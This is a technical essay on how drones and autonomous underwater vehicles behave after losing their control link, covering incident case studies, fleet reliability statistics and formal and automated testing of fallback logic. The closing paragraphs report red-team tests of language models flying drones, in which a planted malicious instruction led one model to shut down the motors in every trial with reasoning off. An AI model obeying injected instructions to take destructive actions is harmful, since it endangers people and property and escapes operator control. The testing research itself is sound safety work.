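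That drone used unencrypted civil signals, and the team controlled it only briefly. It would be much harder to land a large stealth aircraft with encrypted military navigation almost undamaged. A malfunction is the likelier explanation for the Sentinel's loss, because Iran's account requires a rare technical feat, rests on one anonymous source, and came after Iran had already claimed to have shot the aircraft down. However, the Americans never publicly identified a fault that explains where the Sentinel came down and in what condition.

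### The Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9 is a Russian ground robot that carries a 30-millimeter gun and anti-tank missiles. According to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*, Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian Defense Ministry institute, told a conference in St. Petersburg in April 2018 that operators had lost control of the robot 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half.

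Anisimov also said that operators could control the robot from an average of only 300 to 500 meters away among low-rise buildings. That is 11% to 18% of the expected range of 2,800 meters given by Task & Purpose. The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* points out that buildings and hills block radio signals to a ground robot far more than to a high-flying drone. At such short distances, the vehicle carrying the operators may also come under fire.

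The report is fairly credible because an employee of the Russian military was describing the failures of a Russian weapon. But the many articles that repeat his figures add little support, since they trace back to the same talk. Some also introduced errors. Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran 9 tank robot in Syria* (2018) gives the control range as 33 to 54 meters around high-rise buildings. These numbers are close to a tenth of 300 to 500 meters converted into yards, so a misplaced decimal point may explain them.

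By Anisimov's figures, operators lacked control of the robots for at most 3 hours and 17 minutes, and the two long episodes account for more than 90% of that. The 17 short episodes might not count as lost link at all. A robot with a 60-second timer would have treated all of them as interruptions, but one with ArduPilot's 5-second default could have declared lost link in most of them.

Task & Purpose notes that the meaning of "loss of control" is unclear. The robot may have stopped, kept driving or continued to follow a stored route, and its operators may or may not still have had video. The published figures also omit the number of robots and their hours of operation, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Terrain is a good explanation for the short range, but it doesn't rule out jamming or faulty radios in the two long episodes. In trials of other ground robots, an organizer can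 cut the link deliberately and have someone watch what the vehicle does.

### The S-70 over Ukraine

On 5 October 2024 a Russian S-70 Okhotnik, a stealthy combat drone the size of a fighter jet, came down near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine. The first reports were wrong. A local official said Ukraine had shot down a Russian bomber, according to ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east*. Others identified the wreckage from photographs as a crewed Su-25 attack aircraft, according to Overt Defense's *Prototype Russian S-70 Stealthy Drone Crashes In Eastern Ukraine* (2024).

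Video of the shootdown is better evidence. The Aviationist's *Insane Videos Show The Moment A Russian S-70 UCAV Is Shot Down* (2024) describes clips that show two vapor trails, one behind the other, and a streak of smoke that leaves the rear aircraft and hits the one in front. Many people identified the shooter as a Russian Su-57, the fighter that the S-70 was designed to work with, but Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, cautioned that the video could not confirm the identification. DefenseMirror's *Russian S-70 “Okhotnik” Heavy Stealth Drone Shot Down Over Ukraine* (2024) reported an early rival account that a Ukrainian Su-27 shot down the S-70.

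The wreckage also contained apparent parts of a glide bomb. Axe (2024), in *That Russian Stealth Drone Was On A Bombing Run*, concludes from them that the drone was on a bombing mission. A drone on its way to bomb a Ukrainian position would be flying toward Ukrainian-held territory anyway, so its direction does not show that it had gone astray or that anyone had lost control of it.

The loss of control is an inference from the shootdown. Analysts quoted in BBC News' *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* thought that the Russians had most likely lost control of the drone, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming, and had destroyed it to keep it out of enemy hands. This explanation is sensible because air forces rarely shoot down their own prototypes. But the fighter's pilot could also have mistaken the drone for an enemy, or the drone could have had a mechanical fault while its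 link still worked. Neither Moscow nor Kyiv had commented officially when the BBC published its article. U.S. Air Forces Central, by contrast, acknowledged that the crew of the 2009 Reaper had lost control.

If the link did fail, the problem may have been with an airborne relay. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, a Ukrainian aviation expert, suggested to the BBC that the Su-57 may have been relaying signals from a ground station to extend the drone's range. A drone that depends on such a relay can lose contact when the other aircraft turns away or malfunctions. Because the S-70 was shot down, no one could see what it would have done next, and it might have turned for home a minute later.

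### An opponent who chooses the failures

In peacetime, testers can reasonably treat most failures as independent. Suppose a drone loses its link on one flight in 100 and its satellite navigation on one in 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, they occur together on one flight in 100,000, and a tester with a small budget might test that combination last. But if an enemy can cause both failures, they occur together as often as the enemy attacks. The combination is also especially dangerous because a drone needs to know its position to fly home.

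The Iranian engineer's story is therefore useful to testers even if it is false. They can cut the link on a closed range, give the drone a false position and check whether it detects a conflict with its other sensors. They also need to decide what the drone should do if it detects one, since it cannot safely follow a return route without a reliable position.

The engineer said that Iran had developed its methods by studying American drones it had captured or shot down earlier. An enemy can thus learn from a lost drone how later ones will behave without contact, and a procedure that passed its tests before the capture may need new tests afterward.

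### When the enemy gets there first

After losing the Sentinel, US officials considered sending a small special operations team to recover it, and the military reportedly planned to destroy it with a missile. Iranian troops found it first, according to Government Executive.

A gentle landing after losing contact is a good outcome over friendly territory, but over hostile territory it may give the enemy a drone in good condition. One alternative is to crash it on purpose, but Reuters' source said the Sentinel's aerodynamic shape made a catastrophic crash impossible once it had descended far enough. The decision to destroy such a drone therefore has to be made while it is still high, and if the link is down, only the onboard software can make it.

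Erasing the drone's data is less drastic. Government Executive reports that some of the Sentinel's software would corrupt itself without the proper signals at certain points, but that officials did not know which programs had survived. Fox News reports that the bad data stream may also have kept the drone from deleting the intelligence it had collected. Testers can check whether erasure works by landing a drone while it is out of contact and having a team try to extract its data.

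Automatic erasure can ruin a mission when the link drops harmlessly. In the earlier model of brief dropouts, a drone that erased its data every time it declared the link lost would needlessly ruin about one mission in 20 with a 60-second timer, and practically every mission with a 5-second timer.

How much an enemy gains from a captured drone is also disputed. A commentator quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *How valuable is downed US drone to Iran?* speculated that the Sentinel's wreckage would reveal mostly early-1990s stealth technology. Yet the Los Angeles Times reports that US military officials believed China had learned from an F-117 stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia in 1999, so even wreckage may be useful. Khrapchynskyi thought the remains of the S-70 might show whether it found targets with its own radar or flew to preset coordinates. He could already see from photographs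 that its round engine nozzle would make it easier to detect.

### Why the causes stay disputed

The physical evidence often fits more than one explanation. The Sentinel's hidden underside is consistent with both a landing at slightly the wrong height and a crash followed by reassembly. An independent investigator with access to the airframe could probably tell the two apart, but Iran had the airframe and the United States had the flight records. The CIA's failure to reproduce the malfunction doesn't establish its cause either, because an intermittent fault and enemy interference could both be impossible to recreate without the aircraft.

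The causes of more recent losses are also unclear. The US Navy lost an MQ-4C Triton, a large surveillance drone, on 9 April 2026. Axios' *Triton drone crash amid Iran war confirmed by Navy data* (2026) reported that Navy safety data confirmed the crash. The Navy withheld the location, and United24 Media's *US Loses $180M Spy Drone Near Iran* said it was still unclear whether a malfunction or outside interference caused it.

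Two months earlier, an American fighter had shot down an Iranian drone that approached an aircraft carrier in the Arabian Sea, according to a US military spokesman quoted by Janes. An Iranian source said only that the drone had been on a routine surveillance mission when contact was lost. Both accounts could be true, since a drone hit by a missile also stops transmitting. But if contact failed before the approach, the drone may have been flying toward the carrier with nobody in control. Confirming this would require Iran's records.

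## Fleet records of link failures and unattended running time

Accident reports lack the total flights, hours or kilometers needed to calculate a failure rate, but fleet records can supply them. The US military appears never to have published how often its drones lose their links, or how often they then return safely.

### How often links drop

Civil flight campaigns give a rough idea of how often links fail. Skyward (2022) reported to the FAA on 274 flights totaling 165 hours, during which the drones had a full command link 98.22% of the time. They lacked one for nearly three hours in total, or about 39 seconds per flight. If every flight had a single 39-second gap, a drone set to declare lost link after 60 seconds would never have done so. If the gaps all fell on the same few flights, about five could have gone without a full link from takeoff to landing. Converting availability, the share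 of time that a link works, into a lost-link rate therefore requires knowing how long the gaps lasted.

Availability is more useful for judging backup links. uAvionix's *Conducting Extended BVLOS Operations in challenging terrain* describes test flights that imitated a long pipeline inspection in Alaska. The C-band radio link was available 90.19% of the time, the mobile-phone link 97.37% and the satellite link 98.51%. Software that kept switching to the best link raised availability to 99.98%. If the three links had failed independently, all of them would have been down together about 0.004% of the time. The combined system was unavailable 0.02% of the time, about five times as much. The same hills may have blocked several links at once, or the software may have lost time switching.

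Brief link losses often go unrecorded because of how the records define an event. The FAA's *UAS Flight Anomaly Report* form counts the loss of a safety-critical link as an anomaly only if it leads to a mitigation, such as a lost-link procedure, or if the aircraft leaves its operational boundaries. If the lost-link procedure starts after 60 seconds, a 40-second loss would usually meet neither condition.

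The lost-link count depends on the timer as well as the radio, because more harmless dropouts become reportable events when the timer is shorter. Comparing two fleets' lost-link rates makes little sense unless their timers are similar.

### Crash counts and crash rates

Records of crashes are better than records of lost links. Washington Post reporters obtained more than 50,000 pages of military documents for *When drones fall from the sky* (2014) and counted 418 major drone crashes between September 2001 and the end of 2013. Of these, 194 were Class A accidents, which destroyed the aircraft or caused at least $2 million in damage. The other 224 were Class B accidents, which cost between $500,000 and $2 million. A drone that lost its link for an hour and then landed undamaged would appear in neither class.

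The Post's count is probably too low, because it excludes the CIA's covert flights and Army safety officials wrote in 2013 that commanders were failing to report many drone accidents. The ACLU, a US civil-liberties group, noted that the military also withheld details of near-misses, which might have included drones that lost contact and recovered. A separate FAA database, which Flight Safety Foundation reprinted, contains 104 accident and incident reports but not the total number of flights needed to calculate a rate.

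The Post found that links had dropped or been disrupted in more than a quarter of the worst crashes. If "worst" means Class A, that is at least 49 crashes. The newspaper reported that the military's drones had flown more than 4 million hours in total, so there was very roughly one such crash every 80,000 hours. This isn't the rate at which lost-link procedures fail, because the crash count includes drones that had lost electrical power.

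Dividing accidents by flight hours can also change how dangerous a drone looks. About 40% of the 269 Predators that the Air Force bought had been in Class A accidents. An officer named Montgomery told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was unfair to call their accident rate high, because a small fleet was flying about ten times as many hours as a typical F-16 fighter wing in combat. He was right that the raw count misleads, but the Predator still had more than twice the F-16's accident rate per flight hour from 2009 onward. According to the Post, the Predator's rate fell from 13.7 Class A accidents per 100,000 hours in its first dozen years to 4.79 in that later period, when the newer Reaper's rate was 3.17 and the F-16's was 1.96.

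Most faults don't cause a crash. Brito and Griffiths (2009), in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, cite a Pentagon study that found an average of 32 hours between failures for an early Predator. Predators had 13.7 Class A accidents per 100,000 hours, or one about every 7,300 hours, so there were roughly 230 failures for each serious accident. A fault log therefore provides far more evidence than a list of crashes, but someone has to work out which faults could have caused a crash.

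### Autosub3 under the Antarctic ice

Researchers have done this most thoroughly for underwater vehicles. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so these vehicles routinely work out of contact. Beneath an ice shelf, they cannot surface and nobody can fetch them. Britain's National Oceanography Centre lost one, Autosub2, under an Antarctic ice shelf in 2005. The centre wanted to estimate the chance of losing its successor, Autosub3, before sending it beneath the Pine Island Glacier in 2009.

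Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010), in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, based their estimate on 63 faults and incidents from Autosub3's fault log. Autosub3 had developed a fault about every 32 kilometers, compared with every 42 for Autosub2, but its engineers had been deliberately testing it hard. Mechanical problems were the largest group of faults, and relatively few faults were in software. Griffiths, Millard and colleagues (2001), in *On the Reliability of the Autosub Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, also found that failures of an earlier Autosub rarely involved its autonomy.

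Eight outside experts estimated how likely each fault was to lead to losing the vehicle in open water, in coastal water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. They disagreed widely, with average estimates for the ice shelf ranging from 7% to 39%, so the team built separate optimistic and pessimistic models. The optimistic model for the ice shelf relied on only two experts.

Both groups thought the worst faults included a loose line that had wrapped around and jammed the propulsion motor. The optimists gave this a 98% chance of being fatal under an ice shelf, and the pessimists 83%. The pessimists put the chance at 84% for a network failure that had made Autosub3 abort its mission and surface. Surfacing is a sensible fallback in open water, but under an ice shelf it would trap the vehicle against the ice.

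The team then combined these judgments into a survival curve, which gives the probability that the vehicle is still intact after each distance. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, lowers the curve at every recorded loss. Autosub3 had never been lost, so Brito and Griffiths lowered it at every fault, in proportion to how dangerous the experts thought the fault was:

*S*(*r*) = ∏ (1 − *p*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ)

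The product covers every fault that occurred before distance *r*. *p*ᵢ is the experts' probability that fault *i* would be fatal, and *n*ᵢ is the number of entries in the record that lasted at least to the distance at which fault *i* occurred. For example, a fault with a 50% chance of being fatal that occurred when 20 entries remained would multiply the survival probability by 1 − 0.5/20, or 0.975.

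On the optimistic curve for an ice shelf, the vehicle's survival probability fell by about 10 percentage points in the first 30 kilometers but only another 2 points in the next 70. This suggested that the crew could reduce the risk by running the vehicle first in open water, where they could watch and recover it, and sending it under the ice only if no fault appeared.

The first estimate of the chance of losing Autosub3 over the full set of missions that the scientists wanted, with no sea ice in front of the glacier, was 53% on the optimistic model and 86% on the pessimistic one. The centre's director would accept at most 20%. The team calculated that it could meet his limit by redesigning a faulty actuator and monitoring the vehicle for the first 43 kilometers of each mission, assuming that Autosub3 also completed ten short trial missions without a fault.

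The first three missions under the ice went well. On the fourth, collision avoidance failed and Autosub3 hit the ice about 55 kilometers in. It was damaged but still navigated to its meeting point in open water. Three of the centre's experts judged that such a fault had a 58% chance of being fatal to the vehicle. Brito and Griffiths included this fault when they fitted a Weibull curve, exp(−(*r*/3055)^0.5716), where *r* is distance in kilometers. They estimated the risk of losing the vehicle at about 5% for each of two further missions, or 9% for both. Each mission would cover about 100 kilometers under the ice, and the team assumed 48 kilometers of monitoring.

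The published curve gives a 5% risk of failure only if the 100 kilometers include the 48 monitored ones. If the 100 kilometers came after the monitoring, as the plan implies, the risk is about 8% per mission, or 15% that at least one of the two fails. The director approved the missions and both succeeded, but this is weak evidence for either estimate, because both would succeed about half the time even if each had a 30% risk of failure.

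Critics had already objected to basing statistics on one vehicle's history and to using expert judgment to turn faults into probabilities of loss. Griffiths and Trembanis (2007) defended a thorough analysis of a single vehicle but accepted that the judgments could be speculative. Using eight outside experts improved on earlier assessments, in which Griffiths had made the judgments himself. After the collision, however, the team again relied on judgments from the organization that wanted to continue the campaign.

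### Underwater gliders over weeks and months

Underwater gliders provide a larger record that includes actual losses. A glider changes its buoyancy to sink and rise in a long zigzag, moving at about a kilometer per hour. Brito, Smeed and Griffiths (2014), in *Underwater Glider Reliability and Implications for Survey Design*, collected reports on 205 missions by 56 gliders from 12 European laboratories. They counted 63 aborts, meaning missions that a technical problem ended early, and separately counted 10 gliders that never came back.

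A deep-water glider had about a 50% chance of completing a 90-day mission, and a shallow-water glider had a 59% chance of completing a 30-day one. Far fewer gliders disappeared. 97% of deep gliders and 90% of shallow ones survived 30 days, although these estimates are very uncertain because so few were lost. Leaks were the most common cause of aborts, followed by power failures and faulty buoyancy pumps.

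For a vehicle that nobody can help, the abort rate is probably a better guide than the loss rate. Five of the ten lost gliders had been working in polar waters, where crews had little chance of rescuing them. The same fault elsewhere might have ended only the mission. The abort rate may still be too favorable, because the study counted a mission as successful if somebody solved a problem and the mission continued. However, all the gliders belonged to laboratories that had bought them, and the engineers who developed gliders might have run them more reliably.

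When a glider vanishes, its operators first see a loss of communication, whatever the cause, so a glider recorded as a "communications failure" may actually have leaked. In *Analysis of causation of loss of communication with marine autonomous systems*, Brito, Smeed and Griffiths (2014) therefore used a probability tree to estimate the causes.

### What 720 hours without a failure can establish

Suppose an uncrewed vessel runs for 720 hours (30 days) without a failure, as a naval endurance trial might require. The simplest way to interpret this is to assume a constant failure rate λ, so that the vessel is equally likely to fail in any hour. The chance of running for *T* hours without a failure is then e^(−λ*T*).

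The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate λ is the rate at which the 720-hour trial would have finished without a failure only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−720λ) equal to 0.05 gives λ = −ln(0.05)/720, or about 3/720, which is one failure every 240 hours. At this rate, another 720-hour mission would also succeed only 5% of the time.

The bound doesn't mean that the vessel probably has a 5% chance. It means that the trial alone cannot rule out a rate that bad at the usual level of confidence. Longer trials help, as long as no failure occurs:

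| Hours without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of completing another 720 hours at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 720 | One per 240 hours | 5% |
| 1,440 | One per 481 hours | 22% |
| 3,600 | One per 1,202 hours | 55% |
| 7,200 | One per 2,403 hours | 74% |
| 20,880 | One per 6,970 hours | 90% |

The last row requires 29 faultless trials in a row, or about two years and five months of running time.

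The glider record shows how easily an unreliable vehicle can pass a single trial. Deep gliders had 47 aborts in about 4,790 days at sea, or one every 102 days. At that rate, a glider would complete a 30-day trial without an abort about three times in four, but a 180-day trial only about one time in six.

A constant failure rate is a reasonable assumption for some vehicles. Brito and colleagues found that deep gliders failed more often in roughly the first 15 days and at an almost constant rate afterward. Autosub3's faults were more concentrated at the start of its missions, so a constant rate would describe them poorly. Failure rates can also rise as vehicles wear out. If the rate is constant, ten vessels running for 72 hours each provide the same evidence as one vessel running for 720 hours. But the ten short trials would miss any problem that takes a month to develop, such as a clogged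 filter or software that slowly fills its memory.

### When old records stop applying

As with the Fire Scout helicopter, a software update makes past records weaker evidence about anything the new code affects, though records of leaks and pump failures may still apply. Updates that fix known faults can also introduce new ones.

Before one Autosub3 dive, engineers replaced a weak rudder actuator with a new design they had never used. The new actuator overheated and seized, and the vehicle spent most of the mission circling at depth. After redesigning the actuator responsible for another mission's faults, the team nevertheless removed those faults from its risk model. Removing them is reasonable if the repair works, but it assumes that the new part adds no new dangers.

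A change of environment can make the same fault much more dangerous. Eight experts estimated the chance of losing Autosub3 after each of 63 faults, and their estimates averaged about 2% in open water and 26% under an ice shelf. A new environment can also produce new faults. The original fault log came entirely from open-water campaigns, so it could not have included a collision with an ice shelf.

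Hostile action can destroy far more aircraft than an accident rate would predict. White reported in August 2026 that roughly 40 Reapers had crashed since the United States increased hostilities with Iran in 2025, and that most of them had been shot down. The Air Force has just over 200 Reapers. At the earlier rate of 3.17 Class A accidents per 100,000 hours, 40 such accidents would take about 1.3 million flight hours.

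Enemies also undermine the usual argument for sending several vehicles, which assumes that the vehicles fail independently. Under that assumption, if each of *N* vehicles fails with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − *p*^*N*. Brito and colleagues calculated that ten deep gliders would provide about a 95% chance of continuous coverage for 180 days. But a jammer, or a software bug that all ten share, could stop them all on the same day.

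## Formal analysis and automated search for faults in fallback logic

Fleet records are little help with software that has just changed, but engineers can examine the new fallback logic before the vehicle moves. They can check every combination of events in a simplified model, work out how each command could become dangerous, or run the real autopilot in a simulator while another program searches for faults.

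### A lost-link procedure with four states

Engineers often write lost-link logic as a state machine, which lists the states a system can be in and the events that move it between them. An invented drone has four:

| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Linked | Heartbeats stop | Waiting: the drone holds position and starts a timer |
| Waiting | A heartbeat arrives | Linked: the timer resets |
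| Waiting | The timer reaches 60 seconds | Returning: the drone declares lost link and heads home |
| Returning | The operator takes command again | Linked |
| Returning | The drone reaches home | Landing |

The drone flies along a strip of six squares. It takes off from square 1, which it stores as home, and is at first allowed to use the whole strip. When friendly troops move into squares 1 and 2, the operator narrows the permitted area to squares 3 to 6. The operator should also send a new home point.

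The requirement is that the drone never leaves the permitted area after declaring lost link. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, this becomes:

**G**((returning ∨ landing) → inside)

**G** means "at every step", ∨ means "or", and the arrow means "implies".

A model checker is a program that tests such a requirement against a model. It begins with the starting situation, applies every event that could happen next, records each new situation, and repeats this until it finds no more. If the timer advances in ten-second steps, this model has at most 4 states × 7 timer values × 6 drone positions × 6 home points × 2 permitted areas, or 2,016 combinations. A computer can check them all almost instantly, and it would find sequences like this one:

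| Event | State | Drone | Home | Permitted area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone flies out | Linked | 4 | 1 | 1–6 |
| The operator narrows the area but does not update home | Linked | 4 | 1 | 3–6 |
| Heartbeats stop | Waiting | 4 | 1 | 3–6 |
| 60 seconds pass | Returning | 4 | 1 | 3–6 |
| The drone flies one square | Returning | 3 | 1 | 3–6 |
| The drone flies another square | Returning | **2** | 1 | 3–6 |

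The drone detects the loss of contact, waits and turns for home as designed, but still flies over the troops. One fix is to send the permitted area and the home point in a single message, which the drone rejects unless its position and its new home are both inside the new area. The checker then finds no violation in any reachable combination, which proves that the model meets the requirement.

Other requirements concern what must eventually happen. For example, a drone without a usable link must eventually land. The repaired model fails this requirement because an intermittent link can keep resetting the timer until the fuel runs out. The checker reports this failure as a loop between the linked and waiting states.

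Larger models quickly become unmanageable. With a 100-by-100 grid instead of the strip and a timer that counts single seconds, the same four states produce about 49 billion combinations. Engineers therefore leave out details they think don't matter. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) describes how Webster and colleagues did this for a civil drone. They translated aviation rules, such as the ban on taxiing without permission, into temporal logic and checked them against an abstract model of the aircraft's control system.

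Engineers can sometimes check the code itself if the program is small. In *Approaches for Software Verification of an Emergency Recovery System* (2015), Becker, Neumair and colleagues verified all the code on the microprocessor of a drone's emergency parachute using bounded model checking, which examines every possible run of a program up to a set number of steps. A simple last resort like this is much easier to verify than a full autopilot.

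### Looking for unsafe commands and missing feedback

A model checker tests only the requirements that someone has written. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a structured way to find requirements that engineers might otherwise miss. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that STPA covers accidents in which components interact unsafely even though none has failed, as in the four-state example.

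Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent. They then draw the control structure, showing who commands what and what feedback they receive, and look for situations in which each command would be unsafe. Finally, they work out how those situations could arise.

A lost return link, which leaves the operator commanding the drone from a frozen display, is a good example. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe, and each could occur here:

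| How the command is unsafe | Example with a frozen display |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The operator does not order a return because the drone still appears to be on course |
| Given in the wrong context | The operator orders a landing at a place the drone has already passed |
| Too early or too late | The operator orders a turn at a border after the drone has crossed it |
| Too short or too long | The operator holds a turn until the display shows the new heading, so the drone keeps circling |

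According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), analysts divide the causes into two groups: those that lead a controller to issue an unsafe command, and those that stop a command from arriving or taking effect. Losing only the return link belongs to the first group because it can mislead the operator into giving an unsafe command. Losing only the command link belongs to the second because it stops a safe command from arriving.

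The diagram also shows that the drone gets no confirmation that its position reports are arriving. The ground station could acknowledge each report, and the drone could treat a long run of missing acknowledgments as a lost link. The display could also show the age of the last position and hide that position once it is too old to use.

Some commands are safe only in certain contexts. For example, switching off the command link after losing the return link is reasonable only if the aircraft has a current emergency mission. The Reaper that crashed in May 2017 did not have one. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) could have produced a requirement that the crew confirm the new mission before starting the approach, because the aircraft cannot send confirmation after the return link fails.

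System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) does not estimate how likely the problems it finds are, or prove that it has found them all. Two teams could analyze the same drone and find different problems. Its findings are most useful as requirements to check with a model checker or as scenarios to test.

### Automated searches of PX4 and ArduPilot

Full autopilots are too large to check the way Becker's team checked the parachute. PX4 alone has more than 6 million lines of code. Researchers instead run the software in a simulator and inject faults automatically.

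Before building the search tool described in *Avis* (2021), Taylor, Chen and colleagues studied 215 bugs that users and developers had reported in PX4 and ArduPilot. Mishandled sensor failures caused 20% of the bugs but 40% of those that led to a crash. The team noticed that developers often made the autopilot respond to a failure with a default action, such as returning home, and assumed the drone could still carry it out.

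Avis, a testing tool, makes satellite positioning, compasses, barometers, gyroscopes and accelerometers fail in simulated drone flights. Seven sensors and a thousand readings a second give more than 100,000 possible combinations of failures to inject every second. Avis first injects failures at the moments when the autopilot changes mode, because different code takes over then. It reports a problem if the drone crashes or if its flight differs more from a set of normal flights than those flights differed from each other.

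Avis found ten new bugs, six in ArduPilot and four in PX4. Developers had confirmed two of them by the time the paper appeared. The tool also found all five old bugs that the team put back into the code, each within 21 simulated flights.

One of the new bugs appeared when the accelerometer failed while a drone running ArduPilot was less than two meters from the ground. The autopilot abandoned the landing and tried to fly home by satellite positioning, which was too imprecise at that height, so the drone crashed. Finishing the landing would have been safer. The landing took less than 4 seconds of an 80-second flight. The team estimated that random fault injection would need nearly ten hours to have a 98% chance of finding the bug, compared with the one hour Avis took.

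Other tools use fuzzing, which runs a program on many varied or unexpected inputs. Some fuzzers check for violations of written rules. *SAFLITE* (2024) gives the example of a drone that may start an aerial flip only above 10 meters, with enough throttle, and from one of two flight modes. A rule for lost link could require the drone to be returning or landing once the timer has expired, unless an operator has retaken command. These fuzzers can find only violations of the rules that experts have given them.

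*RouthSearch* (2025) describes a search that varied the settings controlling how strongly an autopilot corrects its errors. The search exposed faults in ArduPilot's brake and return modes, including one that made a drone circle endlessly when it should have stopped. At least one set of harmful values was entirely within ArduPilot's documented ranges. Developers acknowledged a bug that the researchers reported.

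*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) examines how an autopilot interacts with the mission software above it. The two layers can have separate lost-link timers. For example, the mission software might respond after 20 seconds and the PX4 autopilot after 60. This gives the mission software a chance to recover first but creates more combinations to test.

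The team tested Drone Response, its own search-and-rescue system, which runs on top of PX4, by varying the timing of commands to return, land, hold or hand over control and adding disturbances such as satellite-positioning noise and geofence breaches. The team ran 11,160 simulated tests over 248 hours, and 77 failed. It then grouped similar failures and reviewed them with the system's lead software architect, identifying eight real faults and three false alarms.

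One fault made the drone ignore a request for manual control during takeoff. In a follow-up with 20 runs for each delay range, requests made within the first second always failed, those made between one and five seconds failed 65% of the time, and later ones always worked. Another fault made the drone ignore a return command during takeoff. Testing these commands only in cruising flight would have missed both faults. The Shadow that ended up in Colorado also lost contact just after launch, though there is no evidence of a similar fault.

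In 18 months of ordinary development, including thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights, the Drone Response developers had found only one of the eight faults. The team tried six of the faults on a real drone and reproduced four. The other two involved geofences, which apparently behaved differently in the simulator. A fault that appears only in simulation may therefore come from the simulator rather than the autopilot.

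The largest search used language models. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)possible*, traced how each operator command affects the rest of PX4 or ArduPilot and gave the relevant code to a language model, which listed possible flaws. Language models then wrote a simulator test for each flaw and checked the flight logs for the predicted behavior. Of the 428 possible flaws, the team discarded 235 because testing them required hardware that the simulator lacked. Another 46 failed the log check, and two experts reviewed the rest, leaving 105 distinct flaws. The team reports no confirmation from PX4 or ArduPilot developers, so the total is less certain than the eight faults in Drone Response. It may also be too low, because the log check missed 6 of 25 known flaws in a separate test.

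Several of the flaws closely resemble the four-state example. PX4 lets an operator move the home point into a no-fly zone during a flight, and a later return can take the drone straight there. It also accepts a new no-fly zone without reliably rechecking the mission already loaded. If the operator changes the home altitude in flight, the drone may reach a waypoint, fail to detect that it has arrived, and stay there. *HIFuzz* (2023) describes a similar altitude problem on a real drone, which flew home through a waypoint very close to the ground. The mission software had specified altitude above sea level.

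These searches are good evidence that widely used autopilots contain faults in the return, landing and handover routines that lost-link procedures rely on. They do not show how often a lost link would trigger those faults, because the researchers deliberately looked for rare conditions. The researchers also introduced sensor failures, difficult commands and unusual settings rather than cutting the link, although testers can cut it in controlled tests.

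### A proof covers only the model

The repaired four-state drone stays inside its permitted area partly because it flies along a strip, where any route between two permitted squares crosses only permitted squares. On a real map, the straight line home may cross a no-fly zone even if both ends are outside it. Wind could also push a real drone out of square 3 while it is holding there. In either case, the proof would still be correct for the model but wouldn't apply to the real drone.

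Timing is another common gap. The model switches instantly from waiting to returning, so it cannot reproduce the badly timed command that apparently made the Fire Scout helicopter drop its lost-link routine. Liang's team found a similar fault in PX4. One part of the software records that the drone has paused while another still sends it toward the next waypoint, so the operator's display shows "hold" while the drone keeps flying.

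Adding a fifth state, "switching", would let a model checker examine commands that arrive during the switch. The checker would find the fault no matter how briefly the system was vulnerable. But an engineer would have to suspect that the switch matters before adding this state.

Engineers can make a model more faithful by starting from the aircraft's physics. *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (2016) aims to derive a finite model from the equations of motion. Engineers can also include probabilities, since ordinary model checking treats a one-in-a-million sequence the same as an everyday one. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) does this for a robot that patrols an area with radiation hazards, including the chance of entering a forbidden zone and the rate of radiation events. The results of such a model are only as accurate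 as its probabilities. They would be far too optimistic if the model treated a failed home-point update and a lost link as independent when one jammer could cause both.

Safety arguments can also rest on the assumption that the fallback is safe. The design in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) makes each drone return to base when its link degrades, so that lost communication cannot directly cause an uncontrolled crash. The rule is sensible, but if the base has moved, a drone that is fully under control can still fly to the wrong place.

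### When a learned component chooses the behavior

Even software that follows written rules can be difficult to check. *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, a presentation on flight software, includes recovery from lost communications among its requirements. It calls cognitive architectures, frameworks for building software that reasons, "not rigorously analyzable" because of their complex constructs.

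A neural network is harder still to analyze, because it has no list of rules to copy into a state machine. Its behavior depends on numbers learned in training, and its inputs may include camera images with too many possible values to enumerate. Retraining changes the learned numbers, so earlier results may no longer apply.

One solution is to assume that the learned component could choose anything. In the four-state example, engineers would let the returning drone move to any neighboring square. The requirement would fail because one of those moves leaves the permitted area. If they then added a runtime monitor that blocks every such move, the model checker could prove that the drone stays in the permitted area regardless of what the learned component chooses. The model checker could not prove that the drone gets home, since the component might keep choosing blocked moves until the fuel ran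 out.

Blocking a move is also harder for an airplane, which cannot stop. At 200 knots and a 30-degree bank, an airplane has a turn radius of about 1.9 kilometers. If it is flying straight at a boundary, the monitor has to start the turn at least that far away, and farther in a tailwind.

*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) reports simulated tests of such a safeguard. In 110 trials, researchers tried to get a language model to fly a drone out of its permitted zone. The model declined in 48 trials, and a separate geofence blocked the flight in the other 62. If those 62 attempts were independent, they would rule out a geofence failure rate above about 5% with 95% confidence. The evidence is probably weaker than that, because similar flights test the same geofence code in much the same way.

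A geofence also limits only where the drone goes. In another test, the researchers planted a malicious instruction to see whether the models would follow it. One model shut down the drone's motors in all ten trials with its reasoning mode off, but refused every time with it on. A drone that falls inside its permitted area has not violated its geofence, so the monitor would need a separate rule about when the motors may stop.

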